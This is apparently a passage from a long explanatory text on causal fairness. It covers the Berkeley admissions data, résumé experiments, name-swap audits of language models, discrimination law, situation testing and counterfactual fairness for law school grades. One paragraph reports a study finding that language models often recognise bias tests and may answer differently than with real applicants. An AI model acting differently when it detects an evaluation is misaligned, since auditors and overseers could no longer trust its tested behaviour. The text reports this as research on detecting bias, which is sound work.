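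The conclusion also depends on which paths the analyst allows by default. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a *skeptic viewpoint*, under which every path from the protected attribute is a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it. They also describe a *benevolent viewpoint*, under which every path is allowed unless it runs through a *proxy*, meaning a variable such as a person's name that the analyst thinks should not affect the decision. At Berkeley, if the analyst considers department neither a resolving variable nor a proxy, the path through it is a problem under the skeptic viewpoint but not under the benevolent one.

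The legal defence of business necessity involves a similar judgment. Plečko and Bareinboim explain that under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a practice that looks neutral may be unlawful if it harms one group more than another, unless the institution's work requires it. A university can hardly admit graduate students without regard to the department they want to join, so the defence looks strong here. Plečko and Bareinboim add that society may be "guilty" of giving women the wrong incentives even if the university has not discriminated.

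The defence can fail even when the causal graph has the same shape. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a US Supreme Court case, an employer required a high school diploma for better-paid jobs, and fewer Black applicants had one. Race affected schooling, which affected hiring, just as sex affected department choice, which affected admission. But the Court ruled that the diploma requirement was not a business necessity, so schooling did not excuse the disparity.

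Even someone judging only the university should be careful about excusing the path from sex to admission through choice of department. If one department had a reputation for treating its female students badly, and women applied elsewhere because of it, the university's own conduct would affect admissions through that choice. Records of sex, department and admission would look the same if women had simply preferred another subject.

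A critic who thinks that sex would not influence what people study in a just society can still agree with everyone else that it did in 1973. Her graph needs an arrow from sex to field of study, because that arrow represents the influence she objects to.

If the critic deletes the arrow because it is unjust, an auditor who uses her graph to explain the records will wrongly conclude that the committees caused the whole gap by favouring men. Deleting the arrow sets λ to zero, which reduces the gap α + λβ to α. The recorded gap is still 14 points, so α has to be 0.14. The critic wanted to blame society, so she would do better to keep the arrow and refuse to call department a resolving variable. The 14 indirect points would then measure the injustice she has in mind.

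### A common cause of department and admission

So far we have assumed that nothing outside the graph affects both where people apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal objected to this assumption in an exchange with Bickel, using an applicant's state of residence as his example. According to Bhadane and colleagues, later papers that use the Berkeley example have not dealt with the possibility of an unobserved common cause. The following invented figures show how state of residence could mislead an analyst.

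| Department and residence | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| History, in state | 20 of 25 | 45 of 75 |
| History, out of state | 30 of 75 | 5 of 25 |
| History, total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Physics, in state | 30 of 75 | 5 of 25 |
| Physics, out of state | 20 of 25 | 45 of 75 |
| Physics, total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Both departments admit half of the men and half of the women who apply, so an analyst without data on residence would find no direct effect of sex. But among applicants with the same residence status, each department's admission rate is 20 percentage points lower for women than for men. History, for example, admits 80% of in-state men but only 60% of in-state women. The gap doesn't appear in the totals because women tended to apply to the department that favoured applicants with their residence status, while men tended to apply to the other one.

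A common cause can also make fair decisions look biased. Department 1 admitted 82% of the women who applied and 62% of the men. It may have favoured women, or the few women who applied may have been unusually well prepared. Bhadane and colleagues mention technical skill in a subject as another possible common cause, since it affects both which department people apply to and how they do there.

### What the records can refute

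Pearl (1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, points out that data can never refute a graph in which an arrow connects every pair of variables. The Berkeley graph is of this kind, so it would fit any admissions records.

The data support the arrow from sex to department, since 31% of the men but only 6% of the women applied to department 1. If sex had no effect on department choice and the two had no common cause, men and women would have applied to each department in the same proportions.

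The arrow from sex to admission is harder to assess. If it is missing and there is no common cause, men and women who apply to the same department should have the same chance of getting in. But in department 1, women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times among so many applicants. So the simplest graph without direct discrimination fails for the six largest departments.

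A good fit wouldn't have proved that the arrow is missing, either. Bhadane and colleagues construct a model in which a committee in effect tosses a coin for each applicant, admitting men on heads and women on tails. Sex affects every decision, but men and women have the same admission rate.

If we allow a common cause, then equal admission rates are no longer required, even when committees ignore sex. What remains is a weaker condition that Pearl derived for problems such as clinical trials in which some patients don't take the drug they are assigned. The assignment is an *instrumental variable*, meaning that it affects recovery only through the drug a patient actually takes, and shares no unobserved causes with recovery. Bhadane and colleagues noticed that sex has the same role at Berkeley if there is no direct discrimination, because it then affects admission only through department. In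 that case, every department d must satisfy

P(D = d, admitted | man) + P(D = d, rejected | woman) ≤ 1,

and the same inequality with the sexes swapped.

To see why, take department 3. If committees ignore sex, we can divide all applicants to the university into those department 3 would admit if they applied there and those it would reject. Let p be the share it would admit, which is the same for men and women because the model assumes that sex is unrelated to the common cause. The men who applied to department 3 and got in all belong to the first group, so they make up at most a share p of all men. The women who applied there and didn't get in all belong to the second group, so they make up at most 1 − p of all women. These two shares therefore can't add up to more than 1.

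Bhadane and colleagues tested the inequalities on the six departments. They started from a prior that treated all possible distributions of sex, department and admission as equally plausible, updated it with the Berkeley counts, and drew a million distributions from the result, none of which violated the inequalities. They also proved that, with two sexes and two possible decisions, any distribution satisfying the inequalities could have come from some model without direct discrimination. They therefore describe the fairness of the Berkeley decisions as "undecidable" from these data. A violation would have been evidence of discrimination if their other assumptions were correct.

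The Berkeley data could hardly have failed this test, even with a million draws. The highest of the twelve sums is 0.26, for men whom department 3 admitted and women whom it rejected. Only 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied there, so the sum would have been 0.44 even if the department had admitted every man and rejected every woman. The highest possible sum for each of the other departments is lower. Even in that extreme case, the test could not have ruled out a defender's claim that the women who applied happened to be people the department would have rejected anyway.

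The limits on the size of the direct effect show the same thing. Bhadane and colleagues give a formula for calculating these limits from the data when there may be a common cause. If everyone had applied to department 3, being a woman instead of a man could have changed the chance of admission by anywhere from −81 to +74 percentage points. The limits for the other five departments are even further apart.

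A second dataset, covering 5,239 PhD students at a large Dutch university between 2011 and 2021, gave the same result. The university awarded *cum laude* to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women, and the gap remained within academic fields. This is evidence of unfairness if field and distinction have no common cause, but if they may have one, the inequalities hold and whether the awards were fair is again undecidable.

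The verdict in both cases depends on an assumption about something the records don't contain. More records of the same three variables would not help much, but records of the common cause might. In the invented example, anyone who looked up where the applicants lived would see the discrimination at once. In a related result about predictions, Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after we have chosen the resolving variables, no measure based on the data alone can always determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination.

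These difficulties concern graphs that are meant to describe what happened at Berkeley. If the critic offers her graph, with no arrow from sex to department, as a picture of a just society, the figures for department 1 don't count against it, just as the league's records didn't count against an ideal in which height doesn't decide position. If men and women someday applied to every department in equal proportions, the university would match her ideal in that respect, but people could still disagree about whether the ideal was a good one.

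## Résumé experiments and discrimination law: changing what the decision-maker sees

The Berkeley records don't show whether the committees discriminated, because the men and women who applied to a department may have differed in ways that nobody wrote down. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing applicants and putting names on their job applications at random. The other differences between applications then average out, so if employers reply more often to one group of names, they must be reacting to the names.

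Résumé experiments come closer than any admissions record to showing that an employer treats people differently because of race or sex. They still rely on a model of the observed world, but that model only needs to describe how an employer responds to the information in an application.

### Employers' replies to invented applicants

The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other had a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington.

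Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points is about what an applicant would gain from eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 points for White names but only 0.5 points for Black names, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

About 88% of the employers treated the two groups equally, but most of these called nobody back. That doesn't show how they would have chosen between Emily and Lakisha if they had liked the résumés, so a few applications to one employer rarely reveal much about that employer.

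For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. They aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

This gap varied between companies, and the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about no more than one of them. Men and women did equally well on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. As with the Berkeley departments, an average effect of zero does not rule out discrimination.

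### Name swaps with language models

Employers increasingly use software to screen applications, and researchers can test it the same way. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen language models pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should be called, for 24,024 pairs across about 6,000 real job postings.

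The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, produced a yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Seven significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, even after correction for the number of models tested.

A small average gap can hide cases in which an applicant lost a callback because of her name. For the model GPT-oss-120b, the gap was only 0.16 percentage points, well within the range of chance. Yet the model gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, choosing the White name in 1,382 and the Black name in 1,421. Race may not explain all of these differences, since names vary in other ways too, and some models don't always give the same answer to the same question.

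Later in 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested five language models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. For example, the gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

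They also found evidence that the models might recognise a test, a problem Bertrand and Mullainathan didn't have to worry about. When the models ranked four copies of one application under different names, they ranked them as tied every time, as they did when the copies differed only in a detail such as a hobby. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. If a model recognises a test, its answers may not show what it would do with real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models identified as bias tests only 2% of the time when asked the same question.

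### What does a name change?

None of these studies changes anyone's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that they assigned names, and that many Black Americans don't have a distinctively Black name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a résumé audit of language models, states that its racial labels are shorthand for the signals that names send.

Names can signal things besides race, such as social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with birth records and found little relation between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in callback rates between first names of the same race and sex. Both results suggest that employers were reacting mainly to race. But a name is a limited signal of race, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge, and employers might react differently to an accent or a photograph.

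A causal graph of these experiments needs a separate variable for the name the employer sees, which signals race. Race affects a person's schooling and work history as well as their name, but the experimenter changes only the name. In the savings example, members of the disadvantaged group lost 8 points through lower savings and 3 points directly. If the direct penalty came from the bank's own scoring, a researcher who sent the bank applications with identical savings and different names would find the 3 points and miss the other 8.

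That is not a defect if the question is how the bank treats its applicants, but it would be a serious one in a study of all the ways race affects people's chances of getting a loan.

### The legal counterfactual

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race or sex, among other characteristics. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court read these words as requiring *but-for causation*, meaning that the outcome would not have happened if not for the person's race or sex. The Court said that to apply this test, we "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

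This test resembles a name swap, though it isn't always clear what counts as changing only one thing. In *Bostock*, employers had fired people for being gay or transgender. The Court imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men, and reasoned that if the employer fires only the man, his sex made the difference. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the two also differ in sexual orientation. Holding orientation fixed instead means comparing a gay man with a lesbian, and this employer would fire both. *Not the Standard You’re Looking For*, an essay on the ruling, notes that three justices disagreed with the result of a test the majority called "simple".

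The but-for test can also miss discrimination that didn't change the outcome. Suppose an employer takes 5 points off every Black applicant's score and interviews everyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant who would have scored 50 without the deduction gets no interview either way, so race is not a but-for cause of the rejection. Title VII covers this case under a second standard, which forbids practices in which race was "a motivating factor". Under another law, Section 1981, a plaintiff has to prove but-for causation, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains in its account of the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling in *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media*.

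Résumé experiments fit these standards well because the employer's perception is what matters. According to Kline and colleagues, an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race influence a callback has at least nominally violated the Civil Rights Act. They are less sure that an experiment alone would win a lawsuit. An experiment can reveal a pattern across a company's job openings, but a real applicant also has to show what happened to her own application.

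European law uses a *comparator*, a person in a similar position who doesn't share the protected characteristic. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favourably, because of racial or ethnic origin, than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow for an imaginary comparator, so a claimant need not find a real colleague who fared better. But someone has to decide what makes the situation comparable, which raises the same question as the two employees in *Bostock*.

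The directive separately treats *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Sending an employer two résumés that differ only in the name can't detect such a rule, because the employer applies it to both applicants alike.

### Holding everything else equal, or letting the effects follow

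*Situation testing* searches existing records for comparators. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. An analyst finds the 50 women and the 50 men whose finances were most like hers, and checks whether the bank refused more of the women. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, object that if being a woman has lowered her salary, men with the same salary are the wrong comparison.

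Their method still compares the woman with similar women, but it now looks for men who resemble what she would have been as a man. To find them, the analyst uses a structural causal model and Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

In their example, the bank lends when a person's salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. This formula doesn't use gender, but gender lowers women's salaries and balances in the simulated data. A woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048 would have had $50,796 and $13,852 as a man, so the method searches for men with figures close to these. Her total under the formula is about $70,000, and as a man it would have been about $120,000. The bank would refuse her either way, so the example shows how the method finds comparators but wouldn't help her case.

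The change matters more for other women. In the simulation, the bank refuses 60.9% of the women, but it would refuse only 38.7% of them if they had the finances they would have had as men. With comparison groups of 50, ordinary situation testing flags 84 women as possible victims of discrimination, while the counterfactual version flags 342.

The bank applies one formula to everybody, so a man and a woman with identical finances get the same answer, and a perfect all-else-equal comparison would find no cases. The 84 cases appear because the nearest men in the data aren't exact matches. The threshold is also low, since the count includes any woman for whom the bank refused even one more of the 50 women than of the 50 men. Alvarez and Ruggieri offer confidence intervals for anyone who wants stronger evidence.

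They say letting the effects follow is clearly better than holding everything else equal if we think of gender as a social construct. This is plausible for indirect discrimination, the legal setting they have in mind. It seems wrong for a claim that the bank treated a woman worse because she was a woman, since this bank would have treated a man with her finances the same way. A court that accepted the 342 cases as evidence of a disadvantage would still have to ask whether the bank's formula was justified.

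The result also depends on the model describing the observed world. In an expanded version of the paper, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) say that there is no ground truth about the model, which represents an agreed view of the problem. But people might wrongly agree on a model of the world as they think it should be, with no arrows from gender to salary or balance. Changing a woman's gender would then not change her finances, and the method would become the same as ordinary situation testing. With groups of 50, it would flag 84 women instead of 342 because the people who built the model had left out a pay gap they disapproved of.

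### Can sex be separated from its effects?

All of this assumes that sex is separate from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this is a mistake about what sex and race are.

They challenge *modularity*, the assumption that we can change one mechanism in a causal model without changing the others. Measuring the direct effect of sex on admission at Berkeley, with department held fixed, makes sense only if an analyst can change which department applicants choose without changing how admissions committees respond to sex.

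Hu and Kohler-Hausmann first apply the idea to religion, using a graph in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass, believe in the resurrection and accept the pope's authority. If the graph is modular, we could have all Catholics attend Saturday services at a Jewish temple instead of Mass without changing anything else about Catholicism or its influence on how people treat Catholics. This seems absurd because going to Mass is part of what Catholicism is.

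They call this relation *constitutive*. A cause comes before its effect, as when someone throws a rock and a window breaks. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it. Removing one hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxide ion with different properties, not water with a part missing. Individual Catholics can skip Mass and remain Catholic, but the claim is that the category would become something else if no Catholics went.

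Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex is similar. In our world, mathematics is "a male-y thing", in the sense that more men apply to study it and people associate it with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see this pattern as part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, so removing it would change what an admissions committee reacts to when it reacts to an applicant's sex. A graph with an arrow from sex to department instead treats the pattern as a separate effect of sex.

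They support this with a thought experiment about an admissions officer who rejects everyone with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the kind of discrimination that worries us about sex and race, because attached earlobes have no wider significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities, rejecting them would be discriminatory in that sense. An analyst who removes such patterns as indirect effects, so that she can study the direct effect alone, therefore removes what makes the direct effect wrong.

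### Which models does the objection threaten?

The objection is most serious for models of an ideal world, because they change social relations for everyone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider a world where equal numbers of men and women apply to mathematics departments, and ask why the treatment of women there should be evidence of whether admissions in our world are discriminatory. In the strictest ideal from the savings example, group membership affects neither savings nor repayment, and belonging to the disadvantaged group has no more social meaning than having attached earlobes.

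An analyst could reply that she needs the label only to identify the people whom the real world has held back. That helps clarify what the label means, but for the rest of the model she still has to assume that savings would predict repayment the same way in a society without group differences, and modularity is her only reason for thinking so.

Changing an attribute for a single person is less open to the objection that social patterns partly constitute the category. If one woman had been a man, the pattern of who studies mathematics would have stayed almost exactly the same. It is also consistent to say that a pattern partly constitutes a category and causes later events. Men's dominance of mathematics in 1973 may have been part of what it meant to be a woman then, and it may also have led a particular woman to apply to history instead.

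Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that the critics overlook how a properly specified model can change a person's other attributes along with the protected one. This answers the complaint that ordinary situation testing ignores how gender affects salary, but not the objection about modularity, because the model still has one variable for gender and another for salary.

Résumé experiments are the least vulnerable to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism, although the two extend it to most interpretations of these experiments. They are right that a name can't isolate race from its social meaning. An employer who reads "Lakisha Washington" may react to everything they associate with Black women. But those associations are part of what the experiment is meant to capture, and the difference in callbacks is real whichever theory of race is correct.

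### Conditions for a counterfactual about race

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart turn these worries into questions that an analyst should answer before asking what would have happened to someone if they had been of another race.

The analyst should say what she takes race to be, why she chose that view, whom she consulted, and what she loses by turning race into a variable. She should also say what stays fixed in the comparison when race changes, whether there is a socially acceptable reason for fixing it, and whether another way of evaluating counterfactuals would give a different answer. Finally, she should consider how race works in the setting she is studying and whether her choices could cause harm.

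Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that many analyses would pass. People who think races don't exist can't make sense of changing someone's race, and people who think society constructs race may not accept changing it in isolation. That seems to leave only the view that race is a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

Most of their questions are easy to answer for a name-swap study. Researchers change only the name on the résumé. They need evidence that readers associate the names with races, but not a theory of what race is. Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people in Chicago for this evidence and dropped names, such as Jerome, that many didn't recognise as Black. The questions are much harder to answer for a study of how someone's whole life would have gone if they had been of another race.

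### Replies from defenders of causal models

The dispute over whether race can be a cause is older than causal fairness. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation". By that standard race is not a cause, because nobody can assign people to races in an experiment. Pearl and others reply that what we can do in practice doesn't determine what causes what. Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour defended this position in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. If they are right, an analyst can legitimately ask about the effects of race in any of the tasks discussed so far, but still has to say what a change of race would involve.

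The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), treat "race" as shorthand for a bundle of narrower things, some of which can be changed. The bundle might include a person's name, their skin colour and the neighbourhood where they grew up. Kusner and colleagues similarly suggest that experiments can change one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this approach because people disagree about what race is, but the disagreement matters less once the analyst has named the part she means to change. Audits and predictions can therefore use attribute changes as long as the analyst can specify the bundle. Analysts can't use this approach to answer questions about a change of race in general, because different bundles have different effects.

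The philosopher Naftali Weinberger points out that most experiments on racial discrimination manipulate a signal of race, not race itself. Researchers can therefore learn whether employers respond to the signal without settling whether anyone could manipulate race. This argument is the best defence of the résumé experiments and of the name swaps with language models. It doesn't apply to Alvarez and Ruggieri's bank, where no one reacts to a signal of gender and the whole disadvantage comes through women's finances.

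The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed in 2014 that some estimates of "the effect of race" describe the result of changing something other than race. Suppose a study finds a racial gap in health after adjusting for people's economic circumstances in childhood. Under the right assumptions, we can interpret this as the gap that would remain if children of both races grew up in the same range of circumstances. The hypothetical intervention changes childhood circumstances and leaves everyone's race the same.

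In the savings example, giving both groups the same range of savings would reduce the gap in scores from 11 points to 3. A government could use this figure to decide whether a savings programme is worth the cost, so the reply works for planning reforms. It may also support some models of a fairer world, provided that the analyst says which circumstances the reform would make equal. It can't show whether a lender discriminates today. Even the forecast of a 3-point gap depends on lenders keeping the same attitude to a group that was no longer poorer, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that kind of assumption.

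## Predicting law school grades: another attribute in the same world

A résumé experiment can give two invented applicants the same qualifications, because it tests only how employers react to a name. A law school predicting students' grades has to use real qualifications, which race and sex may already have affected. Its predictions can still reflect those effects even if its formula leaves out both attributes.

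Kusner and colleagues designed counterfactual fairness for problems of this kind and tried it on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, college grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and first-year law school average. The task is to predict the first-year average.

### The definition and its main lemma

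A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with attribute a and other features x,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. This is Tang, Zhang and Zhang's formula for auditing data, but for the prediction Ŷ instead of the outcome Y. The evidence after the bar is the same on both sides, because everything we know about the student's background factors U comes from the student as she is.

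The main lemma is that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it is computed only from variables that the attribute A doesn't affect, meaning those that no chain of arrows from A reaches.

The proof applies Pearl's three steps to any such variable W. Abduction uses the same evidence on both sides, so the background factors have the same distribution. The action step changes only the value of A. The prediction step computes W from its own equation and those of its direct and indirect causes. None of these equations contains A, since otherwise a chain of arrows would lead from A to W. So W takes the same value whether the attribute is a or a′, and so does any function of such variables.

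A predictor can also pass while using variables that A does affect, provided the effects cancel. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer who wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. People of one race also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Treating redness as a quantity, we can write

X = αA + βU

Y = γU,

where X is redness, U is aggressiveness and Y is the accident rate. A regression on both redness and race works out to (γ/β)(X − αA), which is just γU, so it is counterfactually fair. A regression on redness alone charges people of that race more. Here the insurer makes a fair formula unfair by leaving race out.

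This result no longer holds if race also affects the outcome, because the regression on both variables then also captures that effect. Kusner and colleagues think race does affect the outcome at the law school.

### Three levels of assumption

They describe three ways to build a fair predictor, each needing stronger assumptions than the one before.

At Level 1, the school uses only recorded variables that race and sex don't affect. This requires knowing little more than the causal order of the variables. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex have biased the GPA, the LSAT and the first-year average, so on their account the law school has nothing to use at this level.

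At Level 2, the school postulates an unobserved cause. The law school model has a factor K, called knowledge, which affects all three scores alongside race and sex. GPA, for example, follows a normal distribution with mean

b + w₁K + w₂(race) + w₃(sex).

K has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and doesn't depend on race or sex. The school estimates each student's K from her GPA, LSAT, race and sex, and then predicts her first-year average from K alone.

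Level 3 replaces this single factor with an exact error term for each score. The school predicts each student's GPA from her race and sex, then subtracts the prediction from her actual GPA. If her predicted GPA is 3.1 and her actual GPA is 3.4, her error term is +0.3. The school does the same for the LSAT and predicts her first-year average from the two error terms.

| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
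|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Error terms of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and recorded first-year averages, for students set aside for testing. Requiring fairness makes it about 5 or 6 percent larger than the Full model's. But the researchers themselves think the recorded averages are biased, so some of the Full model's advantage comes from reproducing that bias.

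To test whether the first two predictors were counterfactually fair, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the fitted Level 2 model was the true model of the world. They used it to generate students with their original race and sex, then with another race or sex. The Full model's predictions shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex did. The Unaware model showed a similar but weaker pattern. The result for sex follows from the fitted weights, which were similar for men and women in the GPA equation (0.93 and 1.06) and the same in the LSAT equation (1.1).

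So the test shows how these predictors would behave if the model were right, not whether it is right. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulated data that satisfy the method's assumptions. That is a reasonable way to study an algorithm, but a law school defending its predictions would need separate evidence that the model is right.

### Is this an ideal world?

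The law school model describes the observed world. It includes arrows from race and sex to every score because the researchers think those effects exist. The counterfactual changes one student's race or sex and recalculates the scores with all the arrows still in place.

Yet Kusner and colleagues also write of "removing historical biases as a by-product", and others still describe the method this way. For example, *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that counterfactual fairness corrects, within the assumed causal graph, for the historical barriers each applicant faced. Such a correction sounds like a judgement about a world without those barriers.

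The savings example shows how close the two can come. Its equations, X = U − 4A and Y = 2X − 3A, together give Y = 2U − 11A. If the groups are the same size, the best prediction of the score from U alone is the average over the groups, 2U − 5.5.

| Score with U = 10 | Applicant (A = 1) | Neighbour (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | 9 | 20 |
| Prediction from U | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Both effects removed | 20 | 20 |

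The fair prediction treats the applicant and the neighbour alike, as they would be treated in the ideal world. It also ranks people in the same order as they would be ranked there, so a bank with money for a hundred loans would choose the same hundred people in both cases.

A bank with a fixed cut-off of 15 would lend to both applicants in the ideal world but refuse both on a prediction of 14.5, because the predictor spreads the losses from discrimination over everybody instead of undoing them. If the disadvantaged group were a tenth of the population instead of half, the prediction would be 18.9 and both would get their loans, even though each member of the group would lose just as much to discrimination.

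The predictor can even rank people in the wrong order when there are several background factors. Suppose a person's score is twice their skill plus their luck, except in the disadvantaged group, where nobody rewards skill and the score is luck alone. If the groups are the same size, the best fair prediction is skill plus luck. Someone with a skill of 3 and luck of 1 has a predicted score of 4, and someone with a skill of 1 and luck of 4 has a predicted score of 5. If everyone's skill counted fully, the first person would score 7 and the second 6. The predictor gives skill too little weight because it was trained on scores from a society that often ignored skill.

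The name "knowledge" can also mislead. If a student went to a worse school because of her race and learned less there, she knows less in the ordinary sense. But the model counts that loss as an effect of race, and K covers only what remains. Silva (2024), one of the original researchers, says in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that such names are mostly there to help readers. K may include luck as well as effort, and the model doesn't show that either is a good basis for admitting people.

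The applicant whose fair prediction is 14.5 will still score 9. Silva acknowledges that a bank may not help a business owner by lending to her if her customers are prejudiced and the business is likely to fail. He suggests first screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction, then ranking the rest by the fair one. He would also like others to share the burden of failure, for example through government funds for borrowers or by letting students transfer easily to a less demanding course. These proposals make sense only if the predictor is used in an unfair world.

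### Why equal scores don't make people equal

A counterfactually fair predictor can look unfair to an auditor who compares people who have the same features but belong to different groups. Suppose a test score is X = A + U, where membership of group 1 adds a point, and the prediction is Ŷ = U. Among people who scored 5, those in group 1 have a U of 4 and those in group 0 have a U of 5, so their predictions differ by a point.

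But no individual's prediction depends on their group. If a member of group 1 with a U of 4 had been in group 0, they would have scored 4 instead of 5, but the prediction would still have been 4. The auditor found a gap because group 1's advantage raises its members' scores, so they have a lower U than members of group 0 with the same score.

The same confusion can affect an analysis of outcomes. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, imagines two analysts who study how gender affects hiring scores. Being a man adds α to a candidate's work experience and β directly to the score. Both ask how the score of someone with a given level of experience would change with their gender. One changes gender in a structural model, lets experience change with it, and gets α + β. The other assumes that men and women with equal experience are comparable,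 and gets β. Researchers often write both quantities with the same symbols, so a reader may not notice that the questions are different.

In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, Silva uses a similar comparison to answer an objection. A law school applicant who has done well despite a disability that halves her study time must be exceptional, the objection goes, but a counterfactually fair predictor might treat her as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that the predictor can use both the score she got and the score she would have got without the disability. Suppose she scored 70 and would have scored 80 without the disability, while another applicant without it also scored 70 but would have scored 60 with it. A predictor that averages the two scores gives her 75 and the other applicant 65.

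This works if the model gets the 80 right, which seems to be the hard part. If only exceptional people with the disability apply, their scores will be close to everyone else's, and a model fitted to applicants will show that the disability does little harm. The law school survey has a similar problem because it covers only students who enrolled. If schools selected them partly on grades and test scores, knowledge may be related to race among these students even if it isn't in the population.

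### Does the criterion reduce to demographic parity?

Demographic parity only compares the groups' predictions, so it needs no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it is essentially equivalent to counterfactual fairness. If they are right, the school would not have to build a causal model.

One half of their argument starts with a counterfactually fair predictor. If the background factors are independent of race and the predictor uses only those factors, its predictions are also independent of race. Silva accepts this for the simplest models but not in general, because a variable can be associated with race without being an effect of it. For example, a mother's race affects her child's race but isn't an effect of it. If only the student's own race is protected, the school can use the mother's under the lemma,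 and the predictions will differ between groups. Kusner and colleagues would answer that the school should then protect the mother's race as well, but that decision doesn't follow from the definition.

The other half starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter take its output, call it the latent variable, and build a new predictor that returns it. Changing a student's race in this model does not change the latent variable, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

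Silva objects that giving a number the name of a latent variable doesn't make it a cause of anything. His counterexample involves the scores a person would get in each of two groups, X₀ and X₁, which have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The predictor is the person's score relative to their own group,

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A,

where μ_A and σ_A are the group's mean and standard deviation. Ŷ has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

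A student in group 0 who is one standard deviation above her group's mean has a prediction of 1. If ρ is 1, she would also have been one standard deviation above the mean in group 1, and her prediction wouldn't change. But if ρ is 0.6, her prediction in group 1 would come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. No student appears in the records as a member of both groups, so ρ can't be determined from the data.

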